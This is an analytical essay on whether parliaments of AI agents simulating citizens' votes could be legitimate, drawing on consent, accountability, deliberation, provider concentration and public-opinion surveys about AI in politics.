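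Another suggestion in the comments on Free Systems' article was to publish the results of a trial run before the real vote. If the result was close, people who cared about it would have a reason to check what their agent was about to do, but campaigns would also learn which votes were worth targeting.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, organisers could hold the result until enough of the people represented had confirmed it. If an agent's vote counted only once its user had approved it, many votes would probably go uncounted, and users would lose much of the time they had hoped to save. Cosmos Institute wants to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents and then ratified by people, and a mixture of the two. This could show how many people confirm their agents' decisions when the result depends on it, which neither the village nor Habermolt has measured.

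## Whether a simulated parliament has a real one's legitimacy

Suppose a simulated parliament passes all these checks and then approves a fuel tax. A driver who opposed the tax may accept that the agents predicted everyone's vote correctly and still ask why she has to pay. For an elected parliament, the usual answer is that citizens chose its members and can replace them at the next election, but a parliament of agents needs a different answer.

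### Two meanings of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if the driver has good reason to accept it, and in the sociological sense if she and other citizens do accept it. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls these senses prescriptive and descriptive. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other, since a fair court may lose the public's trust and a popular leader may have seized power unlawfully. A survey showing that most people would accept a simulated parliament would therefore not show that they have good reason to.

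Political scientists also distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's influence over who decides or what they decide, throughput legitimacy from a fair and open procedure, and output legitimacy from results that solve people's problems. A simulated parliament could have output legitimacy if it handled questions that a real one never reaches, and throughput legitimacy if it used a fair voting rule and kept open records. It is weakest on input legitimacy, because people may have supplied only data about themselves.

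People may value having a say in decisions partly as a means to the results they want. Engel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to charities and other organisations on a list of ten. Participants could pay a small amount to have a say in the choice of recipient, which was otherwise random. When a voting rule gave them more influence, they paid more to have a say and also paid more of the tax they owed. However, most of them correctly expected others to vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to direct the money. Such people might be content with an agent that got them the same result, though the experiment did not offer them one.

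### A poll that is never wrong

Imagine a poll that has correctly predicted every ballot in every past election. A week before the next election, it shows candidate A winning with 52 per cent of the vote. The government proposes to cancel the election, put A in office and spend the savings on schools.

Tulchinsky and Mason (2023), in *The Age of Prediction*, ask why anyone would vote or think about public issues if polls became highly reliable, and why a country should not be governed by poll. A blog post, *Do we want to be able to predict an election result*, raises the same question about predictions that are 99.999 per cent accurate. It adds that software covering the whole population might be more democratic than polling stations, which some people find hard to reach.

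Several objections are practical. The poll predicts how people will vote in an election they expect to take place, and they follow the campaign partly because their votes will count. After a few cancelled elections they might stop forming opinions, which would leave the poll with little to predict. Tulchinsky and Mason compare such voters to investors who buy a market index without researching any company, a strategy that works only while other investors do the research. Nobody would notice if the poll became inaccurate, because only an election could reveal the error. Anyone able to alter the software could also choose the government.

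Even if the poll stays perfect, every party can inspect it and nobody can tamper with it, a simulated parliament may still lack a real one's legitimacy. If a woman would certainly sell her car for 5,000 euros, a buyer who leaves the money on her doorstep and drives the car away has still taken it without permission, because a correct prediction that she would agree does not transfer ownership as her agreement would. An election likewise reveals what voters want, but it is also the act by which they give someone power. Until they vote they can still change their minds, and cancelling the election removes that option even if none of them would have used it.

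Prediction can replace consent when a person is unable to give it. Doctors treat an unconscious patient as she would probably want because waiting might kill her. When she is awake, they must ask her, however well they know her. Accurate predictions of what voters want therefore give a simulated parliament less legitimacy than they would if the government couldn't ask voters before an election.

Whether this objection is decisive depends on why democracy is valuable, and Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* discusses three accounts. Instrumentalists value democracy for its results. The perfect poll produces the same winner, so they have no objection beyond the side effects. Lechterman argues that a consistent instrumentalist would even have to hand power to an AI that reliably governed better than voters do. Social egalitarians value democracy because equal power expresses equal standing.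 The poll counts everyone equally, so they may also have little to object to if nobody controls it. On the third account, democracy matters because citizens can see the laws as their own work, which a poll cannot provide, however accurate it is. Lechterman leaves open how much weight this deserves, since many people might give it up for a much more just society.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund takes a position between the first account and the others. He rejects Condorcet's jury theorem as a basis for democracy and holds that a democratic procedure needs only a modest tendency to reach good decisions. If that is right, an election among ordinary, fallible voters can already have authority, and a substitute would not gain a right to rule by being more accurate.

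*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) proposes holding elections but deciding them by a statistical estimate of how people would vote if they were well informed. The model estimates how votes vary with political knowledge among people with similar backgrounds, then recalculates each person's probable vote as if they had answered every knowledge question correctly. Ahlstrom-Vij applied it to a survey of 2,194 people about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for remaining rose from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent, which would have changed the survey's result from leave to remain.

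Ahlstrom-Vij argues that modelled democracy passes a test he takes from Estlund, under which an arrangement is illegitimate if people can reasonably object to it. Giving educated people extra votes fails the test, because they may share the biases of the wealthy. Modelled democracy gives everyone a vote and treats every vote the same way. But someone who voted to leave could object that her side won more votes and lost because of a pattern in other people's answers. That objection seems reasonable even if the model is right about what she would think.

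### Nobody gave the agent a mandate

The example of the car leads to an argument about authorisation:

1. One party may cast a binding vote in another's name only with that person's authorisation.
2. To authorise someone is an act, and no fact about a person's preferences can perform it for them.
3. An agent built from someone's survey answers or online posts has only such facts.

The agent therefore may not vote on that person's behalf, however well it predicts their vote. Some constitutions contain a similar rule. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires public officials to owe their position to a chain of decisions that leads back through parliament to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public power, but only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise. An agent running on a company's servers is outside that chain unless a law includes it.

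The best reply is that the third premise is false for people who sign up. A person can appoint an agent much as they would grant a power of attorney, limiting the subjects it covers and setting an expiry date. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a system in which every citizen has such an agent, which votes on each bill according to its owner's preferences. Someone who has approved this arrangement cannot object that nobody asked them.

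This reply answers the argument for votes on foreseeable subjects, and limiting what the chamber can vote on helps with the others. But a person who signs up authorises only their own agent. The chamber's laws would also bind people who have no agent, and those people have not agreed to obey a majority of other people's agents. Elected parliaments also bind people who did not vote, but they do so under a constitution that gives all adults the chance to vote. A simulated parliament would need a similar founding decision, such as a referendum in which people vote directly rather than through agents.

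### An agent cannot be voted out

Voters can demand reasons from a politician and remove one whose reasons do not satisfy them, and the prospect of removal motivates politicians to serve them well. A language model can produce reasons on request, but they may not describe what led to its vote, and it loses nothing if voters dismiss it. If a representative must be able to answer for its decisions, an agent cannot be one.

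Defenders reply that people can answer for the agent. Its owner can edit or withdraw it within minutes, whereas voters may have to wait years to remove a politician. The law could also make the provider liable for malfunctions. On this view the agent is a tool, so fear of dismissal is unnecessary as long as someone is responsible for the agent.

The owner's power achieves little if owners do not use it, and hardly any Habermolt users have ever revised an opinion. Liability is also hard to apply. A court could not easily measure the loss from a wrong vote that did not change the result, and if 10,000 small errors together changed it, there would be no single victim or obvious culprit. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes how the developer of a simulation, the body that commissioned it and the policymaker who relied on it can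 each blame the others. It also notes that American anti-discrimination law needs a decision that courts can trace to an identifiable party.

Luo and colleagues write about policy simulations in general, but their remedies would suit a simulated parliament. An official record should name who made each important choice, including who commissioned the system and who tested it. The commissioning body should not control the tests. People affected by the result should have a formal way to contest it.

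How far the argument applies depends on what the agent does. Citizens do not have to explain their votes to anyone, so an agent that only fills in a secret ballot needs to answer only to its owner. An agent that bargains or argues influences other people's decisions, as members of parliament do, and those people can reasonably demand an explanation from someone.

### Judging for oneself

On many accounts of democracy, governing oneself includes weighing reasons, trying to persuade others and sometimes being persuaded. When agents debate in people's place, the debate changes only the agents' text, not the people's opinions. Citizens could then get exactly the laws they would have chosen without taking part in choosing them. Lechterman similarly objects that Hidalgo's augmented democracy neglects how people test and develop their preferences through public debate.

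The best reply is that most people never speak at a public meeting or sit in a citizens' assembly, so an agent takes no debate away from them. Delegation is also an old democratic practice. Low and colleagues describe representation as the solution that societies have converged on over centuries, and an agent extends it to people and questions that now go unrepresented.

The reply succeeds for someone who would otherwise have no influence, but it does not cover people who take part now and would stop once they had an agent. If many people stopped, the agents would also have fewer fresh opinions to work from, as with the perfect poll. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) prefer systems that make it easier for citizens to deliberate themselves over proposals that restructure representation by delegating votes. They want AI to add to active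 citizenship without replacing it.

Lazar and Manuali would not automate the parts of politics that are valuable apart from their results. They would also leave fair and transparent procedures to humans where people have unequal power and deep moral disagreements. Although a machine can count ballots without loss, they think something would be lost if it decided how people vote.

Participation may also help the losing side accept a result. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats it as an important test for AI systems, because people examine fairness most closely when a decision goes against them. Its participants could describe their views to an AI interviewer, but they voted on the policies themselves. The driver who lost the vote on the fuel tax might accept the result more readily if she had argued against the tax herself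 than if she had only read that her agent had done so.

Luo and colleagues see a risk to participation even when a simulation only informs a decision. Sharing out public money involves competing values, but a simulation can make it look like a technical question. Authority then moves towards the people who built the model. Legislators who cannot question the model's assumptions have to defer to it, so it replaces their judgement instead of informing it.

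### One company in every seat

A parliament limits power partly because nobody controls all its members. If agents running on one company's model filled every seat, a single update could shift hundreds of votes overnight. The agents would also share errors that no majority could correct. The company would have this influence without being elected, even if it had no bad intentions.

More accurate agents would also give their operator more power to manipulate the people they represent. Luo and colleagues point out that a good simulation of a population helps anyone who wants to manipulate it. Their example is a model of immigrants' behaviour, which a government could use to design better services or plan more effective deportations. Engel expects election campaigns to test messages on digital twins of the electorate. A complete set of citizens' agents would be ideal for this.

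The obvious remedy for one company supplying every delegate is to let citizens choose among models from competing providers. A provider that distorts its users' views may then lose those users. Members of real parliaments are not fully independent either, since party leaders often tell them how to vote.

Engel and his colleagues' tests of four recent language models partly support this reply. They used three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In two versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models readily did so, which shows that models from different providers can have different values. But in the third version, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, all four models intervened more often than human participants did. A chamber divided equally among these models would therefore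 still have favored pulling the lever more than the public did.

If citizens can choose among providers, two who gave identical answers might get different votes. Engel notes that companies do not disclose their models' moral leanings. Competition would help citizens only if they could compare how faithfully each provider's agents represent people like them. Party leaders at least defend their instructions in public and lose seats when voters dislike the result.

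### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of simulated parliaments start from the failings of existing ones. Broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality tend to conflict, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* calls a trilemma. Citizens' assemblies deliberate well but include few people, and referendums include everyone without requiring any discussion. AI mediators still need participants to be present, but if every citizen had an agent, the agents could take part in any number of discussions. Lavi imagines a "democratic swarm" of agents that reads and votes on every bill, which would make direct democracy possible in a large country.

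Lechterman doubts that politicians are only a substitute for direct democracy. They bring in expertise and negotiate compromises, and their work leaves other people free to do other things. He also warns that direct democracy may favour citizens with more education and free time. Agents would reduce that advantage but not remove it, since people would still have to tell their agents what they think.

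Another hope is to separate policies that parties offer as a bundle. Gudiño-Rosero points out that parties have reasons to adapt their bundles to voters but may still not satisfy them. The gap between the winning bundle and what voters want can be large. Suppose five voters choose between two parties, L and R, which disagree about taxes, housing and transport. Each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues.

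| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Transport | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L | L | L |
| 2 | L | R | L | L |
| 3 | L | L | R | L |
| 4 | R | R | R | R |
| 5 | R | R | R | R |

L wins the election by three votes to two, even though a majority prefers R's policy on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Agents voting issue by issue would adopt all of R's programme, and people would get their way in 9 of the 15 combinations of voter and issue, compared with 6 under party L. But voters 1, 2 and 3, who are a majority, would each get their way on only one issue, compared with two under party L. Voting issue by issue would also remove the party that has to make the programme fit together, for instance by raising enough tax to pay for the housing.

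Agents might also represent people who are missing from politics. In the tests with voters from Aarau, leaving out people with low political engagement changed the result, and adding agents for them partly restored it. In *Synthetic Chamber*, Staunæs and Malý propose a constitutional body of AI agents that would also represent future generations and nature. They build on the legal idea of a guardian, who acts for someone unable to act alone. The agents would publish competing opinions that anyone could audit, and legislatures could answer these in public.

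Future generations resemble the unconscious patient because nobody can ask them, so the argument from authorisation has less force against agents that represent them than against an agent that votes for an adult who could vote herself. But nobody can test whether these agents are accurate. They are closer to the delegates in Bostrom's moral parliament, which speak for a theory, and a legislature would have to judge them by the quality of their arguments.

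Fish and colleagues' work suggests another basis for legitimacy, a mathematical guarantee of fairness. Balanced justified representation guarantees every large enough group with a shared view a suitable statement on the slate, and few existing parliaments can prove anything similar about their laws. A member of a minority could check whether the guarantee had been met without having to trust the organisers, which is a real procedural advantage. But the guarantee depends on accurate predictions, and people still need a legitimate way to choose the rule, since a minority too small to claim a place on the slate might reasonably have wanted a different one.

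### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that people prefer AI as a helper. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported two uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The table shows average support.

| Country | AI helps politicians decide | AI or robots decide for them |
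|---|---|---|
| UK (990 people) | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan (2,117 people) | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave decisions by AI the lowest possible score, and almost half gave AI assistance the same score. People who saw AI as beneficial were more favourable to both uses, but the difference was much smaller for decisions by AI. In Britain, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefit went with 0.23 points more support for assistance and 0.08 points more for decisions by AI. A person at the top of that scale would be expected to rate decisions by AI less than half a point higher than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. British graduates tended to be more favourable to assistance than other people and less favourable to decisions by AI.

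An earlier survey found far more enthusiasm. Lechterman reports that in 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people about replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 51 per cent among Europeans overall, over 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. Replacing some politicians may sound milder than letting robots take decisions, and it may appeal to people who dislike politicians. The answers depend on the question, so neither survey shows how many people would accept a particular institution.

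Even using AI to help run a discussion may put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Some read about deliberation in which AI carried out supporting tasks, and others read about deliberation in which humans did. Those who read about AI were significantly less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. These effects were smaller among people who thought AI benefits society or who attributed human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw it as risky. The researchers warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education.

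Such a divide would weaken the strongest reply to the argument from authorisation. If agents act only for people who sign up, those who distrust AI will be missing. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens oppose a bill and 48 per cent support it, but 30 per cent of supporters have an agent and only 20 per cent of opponents do. The agents would then pass the bill with about 58 per cent of the vote, even if every agent voted as its owner wished. Pickering and colleagues found that younger people and men tended to view AI in politics more favourably in both countries, as did people on the right in Britain. The gaps might therefore follow familiar political lines.

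General assurances may not help much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2023 Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government and their privacy concerns mattered more. Specific safeguards may help more. In a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023), cited by Pickering and colleagues, people preferred AI-based public services with high accuracy, transparency and an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved, which is a problem for agents that run on commercial models.

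None of these studies asked people to accept a vote cast by an agent they had instructed. The closest evidence is from Anthis and colleagues, whose participants were somewhat less satisfied when an agent took their place in a budget discussion. The small drop suggests that people may tolerate a delegate for a small task with no real consequences, but it is weak evidence about whether they would obey a law made this way, especially one they opposed.

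### What each use would require

The arguments apply with different force to different uses, largely because people keep more control over some results than others.

| Use | What people can still do | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a legislature | Ignore it | Published methods and error rates, and a way to contest the findings |
| Drafting proposals | Reject or amend the draft | A human vote, with room for people's own proposals |
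| Standing in for abstainers | Vote themselves next time | Each person's permission and a separate count |
| Binding votes | Repeal the decision later | A founding law, personal mandates, legal remedies and independent providers |
| Setting an AI system's values | Object to its answers | Regular checks against real deliberation, by someone other than the developer |

A simulated parliament needs the least legitimacy when it only advises, because elected politicians still decide and can answer for the decision. But Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation's findings enter the official record, later studies may treat them as established fact, including any stereotypes about poor people or immigrants. They would give simulations of marginalised groups a significant role only if members of those groups have helped to produce the data and the results match their own accounts of their lives.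 They also want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and measures before anyone builds the model, since people who see only the finished results can change very little. Agents instructed by the people they represent would meet part of this demand, unlike a panel of invented citizens.

Drafting gives agents influence over the options, so people need to be able to add their own options and vote on the final text. If they can, the draft needs no mandate of its own, just as a civil servant's draft needs none. The vote authorises the text, and the politicians or citizens who adopt it become responsible for it.

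Letting agents vote for people who abstain can be hard to justify. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens vote and support a bill by 33 to 27. Agents for the other 40 then oppose it by 28 to 12, and the bill fails by 55 to 45. Even if the agents predicted those 40 people's views correctly, people who made the effort to vote have lost to predictions about people who did not. Some of the abstainers may have stayed away in protest or because they were content to let others decide. A person kept from voting by illness or work could reasonably appoint an agent in advance, as people already appoint a proxy. For everyone else, organisers could publish the agents' totals separately from the real ones, so that politicians could see whose views the vote might have missed.

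Binding votes have to meet all four arguments. They are easier to defend in a club or a local fund, where members have agreed to the rules, can leave and have little to lose. A national parliament makes laws that people cannot escape, and some of its decisions, such as going to war, cannot be undone. A country could begin with small, reversible decisions and let any citizen replace their agent's vote with their own before the count. Citizens who knew a vote was coming would then keep the power to decide otherwise, which the perfect poll takes away.

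The values of an AI system are a special case because no elected parliament sets them now. When a chatbot answers a question about abortion, its developer's staff have usually decided what kind of answer is appropriate. Simulated delegates might improve on that even if they had far less legitimacy than a parliament. As Leike argued, there are also too many such questions to put to real people, so the case for predicting their answers is stronger here than in a national election.

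Two difficulties are more serious here than elsewhere. The first is that if a company uses its own model to simulate the public's view of what the model's values should be, the result may reflect the values the model already has. Engel's results with the trolley problem show how far a model's values can differ from the public's. An outside body could run the simulation on several companies' models and compare the results with those of real assemblies. The second difficulty is deciding whom to simulate. A chatbot may have users in a hundred countries, and there is no electorate from which to draw the seats. The developer, or a government with power over it, would have to decide how many seats each country gets before any agent could vote.
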